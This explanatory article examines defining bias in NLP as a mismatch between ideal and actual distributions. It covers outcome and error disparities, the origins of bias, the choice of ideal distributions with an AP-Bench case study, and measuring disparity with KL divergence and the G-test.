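# Bias in natural language processing as a mismatch between ideal and actual distributions

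## What the definition says and where it comes from

Bias in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, can mean a mismatch between the distribution that labels or people's attributes ought to have in some application and the distribution they do have in a system's training or use. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy set out the framework behind this definition in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2020), which they had posted as a preprint in 2019. Hovy and Prabhumoye adopted the definition in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (2021) and condensed it into what is probably its best short form, the "mismatch of ideal and actual distributions of labels and user attributes".

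Shah and colleagues define what they call predictive bias through two measurable disparities in a model's predictions. The notation needed to state these disparities is easier to follow with a concrete system in mind.

### The parts of a text classifier

The framework covers supervised models, which learn from examples that people have labeled with the right answer. A simple kind is the text classifier, which assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are text classifiers, as are programs that sort reviews into positive and negative, a task called sentiment analysis.

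To build a classifier, developers start with a collection of texts. Human annotators label each text with the category they think it belongs to. A training algorithm then adjusts the model so that it maps these texts to their labels. The trained model can predict labels for texts that nobody has labelled. Developers usually keep some labelled texts out of training and compare the model's predictions on them with the annotators' labels to see how often the model is right.

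Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through an example with five training texts, all one-line film reviews, three negative and two positive. Their model counts how often each word appears in the negative and in the positive reviews, and combines those counts with each class's share of the training set. It scores the new review "predictable with no fun" at 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for negative and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for positive, so it predicts negative. Its only information is which words accompanied which labels in those five texts. Larger systems use more information, but much of it is of the same kind. Many represent words by embeddings, lists of numbers that an earlier model has learned from the contexts in which each word occurs, usually in a far larger body of text than the labelled set.

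Bias can arise because the meaning of a text also depends on who wrote it. Hovy and Prabhumoye give the example of "That was a sick performance!", which expresses approval from a teenager but disgust from an octogenarian. If all the training reviews came from octogenarians, the model would learn to treat "sick" as evidence of a negative review. That would be correct for octogenarians, but the model would misclassify a teenager's praise as negative. The people whose data trained the model are its source population, and the people it is used on are its target population. In this example, the two populations differ in age.

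A few symbols save a lot of words from here on.

| Symbol | Meaning | For a review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Y | the label: the outcome that annotators recorded, or that the evaluator holds to be true | "positive" |
| Ŷ | the model's prediction of Y (the hat is the usual mark for an estimate) | "negative" |
| A | an attribute: a human characteristic along which one measures bias | the writer's age |
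| P | the ideal distribution, which the evaluator sets for the application | half the reviews positive at every age |
| Q | the actual distribution, in the data or in the model's output | 40% positive for younger writers, 60% for older ones |
| s, t | subscripts for the source and the target population | octogenarians, teenagers |
| ≁ | "is dissimilar to" | |

The vertical bar means "given", so Q(Ŷ | A) is the distribution of predictions for each value of the attribute, for example the share of positive predictions among writers of each age.

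### Two disparities, either of which is enough

An outcome disparity exists when the predictions, given the attribute, have a different distribution from the ideal:

Q(Ŷₜ | Aₜ) ≁ P(Yₜ | Aₜ)

The ideal distribution on the right-hand side comes from the application. Shah and colleagues state that their definition is neutral about the moral considerations behind that ideal, so two evaluators with different ideals can disagree about whether the same predictions show a disparity, even if both calculate correctly. The sign ≁ also does not specify a threshold, so how far apart two distributions must be to count as dissimilar depends on the measure of divergence the evaluator picks.

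An error disparity exists when the model makes larger errors for some values of the attribute than for others. The error is the absolute difference between label and prediction, ε = |Y − Ŷ|, and the condition is:

Q(εₜ | Aₜ) ≁ Uniform

For a numerical outcome such as income, ε is the size of the error. For a category, one can read it as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. "Uniform" has to mean that error is spread evenly over the attribute, with as much at age 25 as at 75. Uniform error can still be large. A classifier that gets 30% of reviews wrong at every age has no error disparity with respect to age. Like the condition for outcomes, this one compares an actual distribution with an ideal, but here the ideal is the same in every application, so nobody has to choose it.

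Either disparity alone is enough for predictive bias, so an evaluator who checks for only one can miss it. Suppose, as an invented example, that younger and older writers each wrote 100 reviews, half of each group's reviews are positive, and the evaluator wants the predictions to match those proportions. One classifier labels ten of the younger writers' positive reviews as negative and ten of the older writers' negative reviews as positive. Its error rate is 10% in both groups, so there is no error disparity, but it predicts 40 positive reviews for younger writers and 60 for older ones. Another classifier labels all the older writers' reviews correctly but mislabels twenty positive and twenty negative reviews by younger writers. It predicts the ideal 50 positive reviews in each group, but it is wrong about 40% of the younger writers' reviews.

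Hovy and Prabhumoye's short form uses "mismatch" for training data as well as use, so a reader who has only that phrase might call a lopsided training set biased. In the 2020 framework, a training set with the wrong mix of people is a possible origin of predictive bias, but the bias itself exists only where there is a disparity in the predictions. Auditors who find too many middle-aged men in a corpus have therefore found a possible cause of bias, and they still have to check the predictions.

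### Four origins along the pipeline

The pipeline is the sequence of steps from collecting texts to issuing predictions, and Shah and colleagues locate four origins of bias on it.

- Selection bias enters with the choice of texts, when the people behind the training data differ in their attributes from the target population: Q(Aₛ) ≁ P(Aₜ).
- Label bias enters at annotation, when the training labels, given the attribute, have a different distribution from the ideal: Q(Yₛ | Aₛ) ≁ P(Yₛ | Aₛ).
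- Semantic bias enters with the embeddings, when these carry non-ideal associations between words, such as a closer tie between doctors and male pronouns than between doctors and female ones.
- Overamplification arises in the fitting of the model, when its predictions exaggerate a difference between groups that the training data contain: Q(Ŷₛ | Aₛ) ≁ Q(Yₛ | Aₛ).

The formula for overamplification has Q on both sides. It compares the model's output with its training data, which may match the ideal perfectly. A developer can therefore choose the right people, obtain the right labels and still end up with a biased model. In the other three cases, the fault exists before the classifier starts to learn.

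Both disparities appear only in the model's output, Ŷ, and the cause of a disparity can't be identified from the disparity alone. If a sentiment classifier does badly on teenagers, its training data may have included too few of them, the annotators may have misunderstood them, or both. Shah and colleagues note that selection bias and label bias usually interact, which makes them hard to tell apart.

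Hovy and Prabhumoye keep these four sources and add a fifth, research design, by which they mainly mean what researchers choose to work on. A random sample of tweets from 2013 contained 31 languages, and about two thirds of those had no treebank, a corpus with annotated grammar that can be used to train a parser. Later projects have filled much of that gap, though English still dominates. The addition is fair, but it fits the definition less well than the other four, because when researchers never build a tool for a language, there are no predictions to compare with an ideal.

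### The source in educational testing

The term "predictive bias" is much older than the framework. Swinton (1981) applied it to the tests American graduate schools use to select students, in *Predictive Bias in Graduate Admissions Tests*, a report for the Educational Testing Service. Scores on such tests are useful to the extent that they predict some criterion, such as later grades. Swinton called a test biased in this sense if, when used to predict a particular criterion in a particular population, it gives systematically different predictions for subgroups who are in fact identical on that criterion. For example, the test would predict lower grades for one of two groups of applicants who would go on to earn the same grades.

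Shah and colleagues quote this statement with "predictive model" in place of "test", and generalise it in two ways. They separate the true outcome Y from the prediction Ŷ, as is usual in machine learning, so that each has its own distribution. They also let the attribute be continuous, like age or a personality score, whereas Swinton's subgroups are categories. They cite psychological research suggesting that continuous scores describe people better than categories do. An evaluator who has to split writers into young and old must also choose an age cutoff, and the size of the disparity can depend on that choice.

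Shah and colleagues make another change, which they do not list as one but which seems at least as large. Swinton's definition compares predictions with how the students turn out. Shah and colleagues allow evaluators to derive the ideal distribution P empirically, but they also allow a theoretical ideal, which describes how things should be and perhaps have never been. The new definition stays close to the old one when P describes the facts. Swinton would have recognised the bias in the invented classifier that called 40 of the younger writers' reviews positive and 60 of the older writers', because the two groups were the same in reality and the predictions for them differed. But if P is an aspiration, a model can predict the world accurately and still show an outcome disparity, which the 1981 definition would not have counted as bias.

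### Why bias belongs to a model in an application

Shah and colleagues fully adopt Swinton's conclusion that no test is biased "without reference to a specific prediction situation", and that the same instrument can be biased in one application and unbiased in another. Both disparities are defined in terms of the target population, and outcome disparity also depends on an ideal that somebody sets for a purpose. Changing the population or the ideal can therefore change whether a model counts as biased, even if the model stays the same.

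A part-of-speech tagger is a program that marks each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Developers have traditionally trained taggers on *Wall Street Journal* articles, most of them written by middle-aged white men. Hovy and Prabhumoye report from earlier experiments that such taggers make more errors on the language of people under 35 and of ethnic minorities. When someone runs one on posts by the general public, the result is an error disparity, so the tagger is biased in this use. Suppose a historian then runs the same tagger, with the same parameters, on the newspaper's archive from the same years as the training articles. The writers are similar to those whose articles it was trained on, and hardly any belong to the groups it handles badly. There is little reason to expect its errors to vary with the writer's age, so in this use the tagger is unbiased, or nearly so.

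The SAT, the American college entrance test, is a real but disputed example. In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, Aguinis and Culpepper describe a 2016 study by Aguinis and others of data from 176 American colleges and universities. The researchers tested whether school grades and SAT scores predicted first-year college grades in the same way for different ethnic groups and for men and women. The bias varied between samples of students, and some of that variation remained after they had allowed for sample size and other statistical artefacts. On this evidence, whether the SAT is biased depends on the college. Dahlke and Sackett, using a new index they had developed, concluded instead in 2022 that the bias is small and that the predicted grades for under-represented groups are somewhat higher than the grades they go on to earn. Aguinis is a party to this dispute,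 so his account of it calls for some caution. The logical point holds whichever side is right, because one has to compare the colleges to find out.

The claim "this model is unbiased" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a target population, an outcome or an attribute. For outcome disparity, it also needs to specify an ideal distribution. If a model shows no disparity on one benchmark, that result applies only to the people and purpose the benchmark represents.

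### The problem the framework was meant to solve

NLP researchers had long known that a model trained on one kind of text, such as newswire, does poorly on another, such as social media, and work on domain adaptation tries to fix this. By the late 2010s it was clear that the same thing happens between groups of people, since language varies with age, region and background much as it varies between a newspaper and a blog. Many papers offered remedies, but Shah and colleagues complained that each did so on its own terms, often without making clear which bias it addressed or where that bias came from. As a result, they argued, "bias" could mean quite different things in different papers. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, still find divergent meanings across 6,520 articles.

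They also complained that researchers treated the symptoms of bias. Correcting a model's predictions can leave the origin of the bias untouched, so researchers have to discover the problem again in the next system. A remedy for one origin may also do nothing for another. For example, annotators sometimes label harmless banter as hate speech because they don't know the conventions of the group that wrote it. If a developer mistakes the resulting disparity for selection bias and gathers more texts by that group, the same annotators will add more wrong labels. Retraining the annotators, or choosing ones who know the dialect, would address the cause. This is the best argument for a framework that separates origins from disparities, and it holds even if some kinds of bias don't fit into a formula.

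*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) also applies the common form of the definition to image generators, which have no labels to predict. It defines the bias for an attribute as the share of generated images that show it minus the share in an ideal reference distribution. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) applies the same form to data alone, defining representativeness bias as a divergence between the protected attributes in a dataset and those in a reference population. This is close to what Shah and colleagues mean by selection bias.

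### Nearly inevitable, and not always harmful

Shah and colleagues call bias "nearly inevitable in statistical models". They hold that every model that makes errors is bound to have disparities over some human attributes, including attributes it was not given as input. Taken literally, this claim is almost trivial, because chance alone will usually make a model's error rates differ by handedness or month of birth. The existence of some disparity is therefore weak evidence of anything, and its size and whether it recurs in new data matter more. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) makes recurrence part of its definition, describing bias in large language models as a replicable, non-random deviation from a reference distribution of intended or fair responses. The claim has a less trivial consequence for evaluators, who cannot test every attribute and must choose some in advance. Shah and colleagues concede that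 an attribute that looks innocuous today may turn out to matter.

Shah and colleagues point out that a bias need not be harmful, since it can serve as a prior, an expectation held before seeing the evidence. Jurafsky and Martin's film review classifier leans towards "negative" before it reads a word because three of its five training reviews were negative. This helps if three in five reviews really are negative. Hovy and Prabhumoye make the same argument, and add that a prior causes trouble when it persists against contrary evidence or when somebody applies it in an area for which it was not meant. Shah and colleagues also give the example of a dialogue system for elderly people, which might reasonably work differently from one for teenagers.

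In these examples, "bias" has a looser meaning than in the formulas. If the evaluator wants a system to treat older and younger users differently, and it does so to the desired degree, its predictions match the ideal and there is no outcome disparity. The system then shows a harmless difference between groups. It shows predictive bias in the strict sense only if that difference departs from the ideal or if its errors affect some people more than others.

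## Choosing the people, the attribute and the ideal distribution

Before measuring anything, an evaluator has to settle on a target population, an attribute and, for outcome disparity, an ideal distribution.

### Which people, and whose attribute

The target population is often narrower than it sounds. A shop's review classifier will process texts from people who write reviews, and many customers never do. The usual test on held-out texts won't reveal that the developers have the wrong people in mind because, as Shah and colleagues point out, those texts come from the same population as the training texts. The evaluator also has to decide whether to count people or texts. If a handful of users write half the posts on a site, an audit that counts posts will give those users half the weight.

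The attribute may belong to the author of a text, to a person the text mentions, or to its reader. With the taggers trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the attribute belongs to the author. With image captions, it belongs to the people in the picture. Shah and colleagues cite work in which captioning models mentioned women too often in pictures with ovens and men too often in pictures with snowboards. This can be shown without knowing who wrote the training captions. The reader's attributes matter when a system gives answers, because the same advice can be right for a user of 25 and wrong for one of 80.

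Researchers use the same words for different groups of people, such as those a text mentions and those who write it, so the groups are easy to confuse. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in NLP, lists three findings that papers have presented as self-evident racial bias. Embeddings place names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words. Sentiment systems give sentences with such names different intensity scores from sentences with names associated with European Americans. Toxicity detectors rate tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. The first two findings concern people whom a text mentions, and the third concerns people who write. A filter could treat all names alike and still flag Black users' posts too often.

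Evaluators seldom observe the attribute directly. A name or a turn of phrase is only a clue to someone's ethnicity. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) studied the characters that language models invent. They set their labelling program to use only explicit evidence in the text, and not to infer identity from names, occupations or cultural cues. Even so, they had to compare the gender stated in a text with official figures for sex, which is a different attribute, and they kept gender out of their main score.

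### Attributes nobody thought to check

An audit will miss disparities along attributes missing from its list, which Shah and colleagues call "unknown unknowns". The lists in use are short. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published over ten years in four leading venues. Of these, 151 examined gender, 57 race or ethnicity, 39 age, 36 religion and 25 nationality. Gender deserves attention, but it probably leads partly because English marks it in pronouns, which makes it easy to study.

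Gaps in official statistics narrow the choice further. Zheng and colleagues looked for population figures for 12 places, mostly whole countries, and found usable ones for religion in 11, sexual orientation in six and race or ethnicity in five. An evaluator cannot compare a model's output with a group's share of the population if nobody has counted that group.

No procedure removes this problem, but two habits reduce it. Shah and colleagues recommend documenting data better, which would let later researchers test an attribute that the first ones ignored. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to start from the experience of the people a system affects. Those people are likely to notice a failure long before anyone records it in a dataset.

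### Candidates for the ideal

Zheng and colleagues begin with a case that leaves much room for disagreement about P. They asked six language models, 30 times each, to create a character who is a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. To judge whether that is too many, an evaluator needs a figure to compare it with, and several are available.

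| Ideal | Share of women among invented US chief executives |
|---|---|
| Current shares in the population | 49.8% |
| Current shares in the occupation | 33.0% |
| Equal shares for every category | 50.0% |
| The training data | whatever share the training texts contain |
| A direction of change | no figure, only "more than now" or "fewer than now" |

For this prompt, the models overshot all three figures, so the choice between them affects only the size of the disparity. With other results, the choice could also affect its direction. If 40% of a model's chief executives were women, the model would have too many women by the occupational figure and too few by the other two.

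For the review classifier, the ideal was a distribution of labels for each group, P(Y | A). An invented character has no attribute until the model assigns one, so the ideal here is a distribution of the attribute across characters.

Population shares count every resident once, and census offices publish many of them. But if a system matches these shares, small groups rarely appear. If a group makes up 2% of the characters, a reader of 30 stories will more often than not meet none of its members. The national population is also the wrong reference for many systems, such as a tool that only hospital patients use.

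The current shares of each group within an occupation are a suitable ideal for a realistic simulation of a workforce. Shah and colleagues give the standard reason for not using them elsewhere, which is that most people would not call the actual gender split in computer science ideal. If an evaluator uses that split as the ideal, a model that reproduces it has no outcome disparity by definition.

Equal shares require no statistics and treat no group as the default. Many studies assume them, often without argument. With two groups of similar size, they are practically the same as population shares, but with more groups the result starts to depend on the evaluator's list of categories. Zheng and colleagues use seven religious categories for Egypt, where about 95% of people are Muslim and nearly all the others Christian. Under equal shares, one in seven invented Egyptians should be Hindu and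 one in seven Jewish. Splitting any category in two would raise its members' combined share from one in seven to one in four.

The training data are always available, and using them as the ideal distribution isolates what the model added. Shah and colleagues treat the captions this way, arguing that the models depart from the training captions even if those captions are accepted as ideal. The drawback is that every fault in the data becomes part of the standard. If the annotators mislabelled a group's texts, a model that copies their mistakes will appear unbiased.

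When people cannot agree on an ideal distribution, Shah and colleagues suggest choosing an ideal direction, such as moving towards a uniform distribution of pronouns for computer scientists. People who disagree about whether the share of women should be 40% or 50% can still agree that 20% is too low. But the formula for outcome disparity requires an ideal distribution, P. With only a direction, an evaluator can compare two versions of a model but can't say how large the disparity is in either. A direction also sets no limit, so a developer told only to increase the share of women would have no grounds for objecting to a model that makes every chief executive a woman.

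Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that a call to make minorities more visible doesn't define an ideal distribution until someone specifies which groups' shares should grow, by how much, and which groups' shares should shrink to compensate. One simple version multiplies each group's population share by a weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a group makes up 10% of the population and gets a weight of 3, while everyone else gets a weight of 1, its new share is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Whoever chooses the weight of 3 has to justify it, and group size alone isn't enough, because a small group may not be disadvantaged and a large one may face exclusion.

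### Two beliefs about recorded data

People disagree about ideals partly because they disagree about facts. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the construct space, which contains the qualities on which someone would like to base a decision, from the observed space, which contains the available measurements. For example, a college might want to admit applicants with grit (passion and perseverance towards a goal). It can't observe grit directly, so it uses a questionnaire score. Since nobody can inspect the construct space, anyone who uses the measurements has to assume something about how they relate to the qualities.

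One assumption is that what you see is what you get, meaning that the distance between any two people in the observed space differs from their distance in the construct space by at most a small amount. Friedler and colleagues suggest something like 0.01. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups have similar abilities for the task, so a large difference between groups in the data must come from how the data was produced or recorded. Friedler and colleagues show that an algorithm can guarantee similar decisions for similar people only under the first assumption, while a guarantee against discrimination between groups requires the second.

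*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the important difference is between the two worldviews, and that it is misguided to describe this as a conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups, as people often do. Someone who trusts the data can express that trust through a measure of similarity between individuals, or through a group measure that allows outcomes to differ wherever the recorded rates differ.

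In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) express the two worldviews as equations, which show what each implies for P. Y′ is the outcome that matters and Y is the recorded one. In criminal justice, Y′ might be whether a person commits another crime and Y whether the records show one. Police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime, so the records may exaggerate the difference between the groups. One worldview holds that the data show people as they are, so Y′ = Y, and the other holds that the groups are equal, so Y′ is independent of the attribute.

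Under the belief in equality, the appropriate test is demographic parity, which requires the model to give each prediction at the same rate in every group. For predictive bias, the ideal P(Y | A) is then the same for every value of A. Under the belief that the records are accurate, the appropriate test is equalised odds, which requires the model to give each prediction at the same rate to people with the same recorded outcome, whatever their group. The recorded rates can then serve as the ideal, even where they differ between groups.

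Yeom and Tschantz also work out the effects of being wrong about whether two groups differ. If the true rates are 60% and 40%, a model that satisfies demographic parity has an accuracy, averaged over the two groups, of at most 1 minus half the difference between the rates, which is 90%. The opposite mistake, treating a false difference as real, has no such limit. If the true rates are equal but the records show a difference of 20 percentage points, a model that predicts the records perfectly satisfies equalised odds and reproduces the whole false difference in its predictions.

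They doubt that either extreme holds in practice, so they add a number α between 0 and 1 for the fraction of the recorded difference that is real. If α is 0.5 and the recorded difference is 20 points, the predictions may differ by at most 10 points. This is a more sensible worldview, but an evaluator usually can't calculate α from the data, because nobody has measured Y′. The evaluator must instead base α on outside evidence, such as studies of arrest rates, or on judgement.

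The belief in equality can also be read as a preference rather than a factual belief. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2021), in *The (Im)possibility of fairness*, allow that someone may think groups differ in performance and still prefer to treat them as equal, because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but evidence about α can change the mind only of someone who holds equality as a factual belief.

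For chief executives, the two worldviews lead to different rows of the table. If women and men were equally likely to become chief executives, women's share of chief executives would equal their share of the population, so the belief in equality leads to 49.8%. The same belief does not lead to equal shares for every category. In Egypt, for example, the population shares of different religions are very far from equal. Someone who thinks the labour market already reflects ability and preference would see no need to correct the occupational figure of 33.0%. But even an accurate figure for who runs companies does not settle who should appear in a story about a chief executive.

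### Turning a statistic into a standard

Zheng and colleagues start from that gap. A reference distribution records what some population looks like, and they hold that it becomes a target, their word for an ideal, only after the evaluator has made four commitments:

1. The evaluator says what is being distributed, for what use, and what counts as one unit. In their study it is the chance of appearing as the holder of a role in a named country, and each invented character counts once.
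2. The evaluator says whose representation matters and why. They choose the residents of the country named in the prompt.
3. The evaluator chooses a rule for dividing up the shares. They give every resident equal weight, since nobody has defended a reason to do otherwise, and this produces population shares.
4. The evaluator picks categories and a source of numbers, such as a census.

These commitments yield a target and a score, but Zheng and colleagues call the score a measure of unfairness only if two further premises hold. The first is that unfairness, for this kind of output, is divergence from the target that would survive an examination of every candidate target. The second is that the score they can calculate is close to that divergence. This requires a finite sample to represent the model's long-run behaviour, census figures to represent the relevant public, and the few candidates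 they examined to represent all possible ones. Drawing more samples helps only with the first of these requirements.

They applied the scheme in a benchmark called AP-Bench. Six models, among them GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote about a doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive or cleaner in each of the 12 places. Each model produced 30 texts for every combination of role, place, format (a story or a character sketch) and type of prompt, for a total of 8,640 texts per model and 51,840 in all. The main score averages the divergence from population shares for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The models scored between 0.508 and 0.606. With samples of this size, a model that matched the population exactly would almost never score above 0.033, so chance can't explain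 the result.

AP-Bench's main results come from prompts that required the model to state race, religion and sexual orientation, because models mentioned these attributes too rarely to score when the prompt did not ask for them. In a separate experiment, asking for one attribute at a time produced different distributions from asking for all of them at once. The scores show what models write when a prompt requires them to specify an identity, which may not resemble what they write for an ordinary user.

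Zheng and colleagues then replaced population shares with equal shares and changed nothing else. Every model's main score fell by only 0.04 to 0.07, because larger rises and falls in individual cells (each a combination of one attribute, place, format and role) partly cancelled out. The average change in a cell, ignoring its sign, was between 0.279 and 0.355, depending on the model. They also tried three thresholds for an acceptable divergence. Between 12.8% and 40.0% of the cells, by weight, crossed the threshold, depending on the model and the threshold used. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max swapped places at the bottom of the ranking.

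A calculation with the paper's US figures for sexual orientation shows how much the score depends on the chosen ideal. About 94% of American adults in the survey it uses are straight. Measured against that population, a set of characters who are all straight has a divergence of only about 0.03, which is nearly perfect, while a set who are all gay or lesbian has one of about 0.93, which is close to the maximum. If the ideal is instead equal shares for the survey's four categories, both sets score about 0.55. An evaluator who reports a score without its ideal therefore leaves out most of the information needed to interpret it.

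### Population shares or occupational shares

For prompts that name a role and a place, Zheng and colleagues accept population shares as the ideal distribution but reject occupational shares. They argue that today's workforce is the product of schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination. Employment statistics record the outcome but don't distinguish its just causes from its unjust ones. An evaluator who uses those statistics as the ideal is aiming to match the effects of both. That may be reasonable in a labour-market simulation or a historical reconstruction, but the evaluator has to state and defend that aim.

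The choice of ideal distribution affects how biased a model appears. If all the nurses in the models' American stories are women, their gender distribution can be much closer to the occupational figures than to the population figures. If all the engineers are women, their distribution can be much farther from the occupational figures than from the population figures. Using occupational shares as the ideal therefore rewards a model for making its nurses women and penalizes it for making its engineers women, which makes those shares a very poor standard for detecting occupational stereotypes.

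The argument against occupational shares as a default is convincing, but the argument for population shares is weaker because it rests on a premise that Zheng and colleagues don't derive. They assume that when a prompt names a country and leaves the character open, it matters whether members of that country's public appear, although the prompt names an occupation too. They concede that the wording does not force this reading, and they list other publics that might count, including citizens, the intended audience, speakers of the language and users of the deployed system. They also don't claim that residence is neutral, since borders and migration have a history, as hiring does.

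Because the rule sets the same target for every role, applying it to age would require some chief executives to be young children. This doesn't refute the rule, since AP-Bench leaves out age and the rule allows exceptions for any distinction that somebody can defend as relevant. But it means that population shares are a plausible ideal only for attributes with no legitimate connection to the role. People who disagree about the ideal share of women in engineering often disagree about whether gender has such a connection.

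For open-ended stories, population shares are probably a better default than occupational shares. A defender of occupational shares could argue that readers learn about the world from examples, so a model that always shows women running half of all companies makes the labour market look more equal than it is. That is a fair worry about a textbook or a news summary, but in fiction it seems weaker than the worry that readers who keep meeting male executives will conclude that the job is for men. Where more than one ideal is defensible, Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores across them, which would be good practice for other benchmarks too.

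### The objection that bias is a claim about harm

Blodgett and colleagues object to work that only chooses among distributions. They argue that calling a system's behaviour biased means calling it bad, so anyone who does so should explain what is harmful about it, in what way, to whom and why. Most of the papers they surveyed did not explain this adequately. About a third had no apparent moral concern and often addressed only the system's performance. Another 16% gave vague motivations or none. Thirty papers mentioned unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it.

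Blodgett and colleagues' main example is African-American English. Several studies had shown that taggers and parsers do worse on it, and had treated this as a gap in performance. Blodgett and colleagues think this misses most of what is wrong. Many Americans regard the dialect as bad English, and its speakers face discrimination for it in schools, in housing and in court. A filter that marks their posts as offensive adds to this stigma, removes their words from public view and pressures them to write differently.

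The last of these harms can even reduce the measured disparity. If speakers of the dialect learn to avoid it online, the filter will make fewer mistakes on their posts, although they are worse off than before. Other harms don't appear in the statistics. For example, a model could make half of its chief executives women but describe each of them by her clothes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit, because a correct mix of characters can coexist with stereotyped or demeaning portrayals. No choice of P addresses whether anyone should build the system.

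Shah and colleagues could reply that they leave the choice of the ideal distribution, P, to the evaluator and expect it to reflect "evolving standards and norms". An evaluator with a theory of harm can therefore build it into P, and can revise P as the theory improves without changing the formulas.

This reply is sufficient for harms that consist of wrong proportions, such as too many harmless posts removed from one group, because a well-chosen P captures them. No choice of P captures other kinds of harm. The objection also still applies to the choice of P itself. Evaluators now have to do all the moral reasoning before they apply the formula, and nothing in the framework makes them do it. Someone can copy P from a table of employment statistics and compute a precise disparity without ever mentioning a person who is worse off. Stating P is still useful, because two evaluators who get different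 results can compare their ideals, which is easier than comparing two unstated senses of the word "bias".

Researchers seem to rarely do this reasoning unprompted. Ghosh and Wilson found that 155 of the 189 papers they examined gave no working definition of bias. These papers said that biases exist and can do harm, but gave only a mathematical or technical definition. A paper that adopted the definition of predictive bias and said no more would presumably count among the 155.

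An evaluator can choose better by writing down the harm first, because it determines many of the other choices. Suppose the harm is that a toxicity filter removes harmless posts by speakers of African-American English. Then the target population is the site's users, the attribute is the author's dialect, and the ideal is that the filter removes the same share of harmless posts in every dialect. Writing down the harm also reveals a gap in the plan, because a sample of current posts will miss users who have already left or changed how they write.

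## Measuring outcome disparity

Once the target population, the attribute and the ideal distribution are settled, an evaluator can often measure outcome disparity without labelling any texts. The evaluator runs the model on texts from that population and calculates, for each value of the attribute, the share of texts that receive each prediction. These shares are an estimate of Q(Ŷ | A). The evaluator then calculates how far they are from the ideal, P(Y | A), and checks whether chance alone would often produce a gap that large in a sample of that size.

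In an invented example, a website uses a classifier to flag toxic comments from two groups of users. The evaluator decides that the classifier should ideally flag 10% of each group's comments, then runs it on 1,000 comments from each group. It flags 100 from the first group and 180 from the second. The first group's rate matches the ideal, so only the second group has an outcome disparity.

### The log-likelihood ratio and the KL divergence

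Shah and colleagues propose the log-likelihood ratio as the central measure of disparity. They print it like this:

D(Y, Ŷ | A) = 2(log p(Y | A) − log p(Ŷ | A))

Here p(Y | A) is the ideal probability of an outcome and p(Ŷ | A) is its actual probability. The formula scores one outcome at a time, so the second group gets two scores. With natural logarithms, they are:

| Outcome | Ideal | Model | Printed ratio |
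|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.10 | 0.18 | −1.176 |
| Not flagged | 0.90 | 0.82 | +0.186 |

The score is negative for an outcome that the model gives too often and positive for one that it gives too rarely. To get one number for the group, the evaluator has to average the two scores, weighting each outcome by its probability. Shah and colleagues don't specify whether to use the model's probabilities or the ideal ones, and this choice determines the sign of the result. The model's weights give 0.18 × (−1.176) + 0.82 × 0.186, or about −0.059. The ideal weights, 0.10 and 0.90, give about +0.050. The sign doesn't show whether the model flags too much or too little, because the average is never positive with the model's weights and never negative with the ideal ones, whichever way the model errs.

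Both averages are versions of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Shah and colleagues offer as a "secondary, more scalable alternative":

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) / P(y)]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. For the second group, KL(Q ‖ P), which puts the model's distribution first as Shah and colleagues do, is 0.18 × log(0.18 / 0.10) + 0.82 × log(0.82 / 0.90), or about 0.0295 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Putting the ideal first gives KL(P ‖ Q), which is about 0.0250 nats. Averaging the printed ratio with the model's weights gives −2 × KL(Q ‖ P), and averaging it with the ideal's weights gives 2 × KL(P ‖ Q). Once the evaluator has averaged the ratio, the central measure and its alternative therefore give the same information, so a report can just give the KL divergence and state which distribution came first.

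### Testing the gap against chance

The KL divergence measures the size of a gap but doesn't show whether the gap could be an accident of sampling. The G-test, a standard test for counts, does this with the same quantity. For each outcome it compares the observed count O with the count E that the ideal would lead one to expect:

G = 2 Σ O log(O / E) = 2N × KL(Q ‖ P)

N is the number of comments. With two possible outcomes, G exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time if the model's true rate equals the ideal. For the second group, G is 2 × 1,000 × 0.0295, or about 59, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the disparity.

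Suppose the evaluator had only 50 comments from that group and the model flagged nine of them. The rate is still 18% and the KL divergence is still 0.0295, but G is about 2.9, below the threshold. An exact calculation, which is safer for samples this small, leads to the same conclusion, since a model with a true rate of 10% would flag nine or more comments out of 50 about 6% of the time. This result doesn't rule out a disparity. A 95% confidence interval for the model's true rate runs from just under 10% to about 31%, so the disparity could also be much larger than the one observed. At a rate of 18%, the evaluator would need about 66 comments for G to cross the threshold.

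In very large samples, by contrast, even trivial gaps can be statistically significant. With a million comments and a rate of 10.1%, G would be about 11, which is clearly significant, but few people would care about a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. An evaluator should therefore report the size of the gap alongside the test. The test also assumes that the comments are independent. If a few prolific users wrote most of the sample, it contains less information than N independent comments would, and G is too large.

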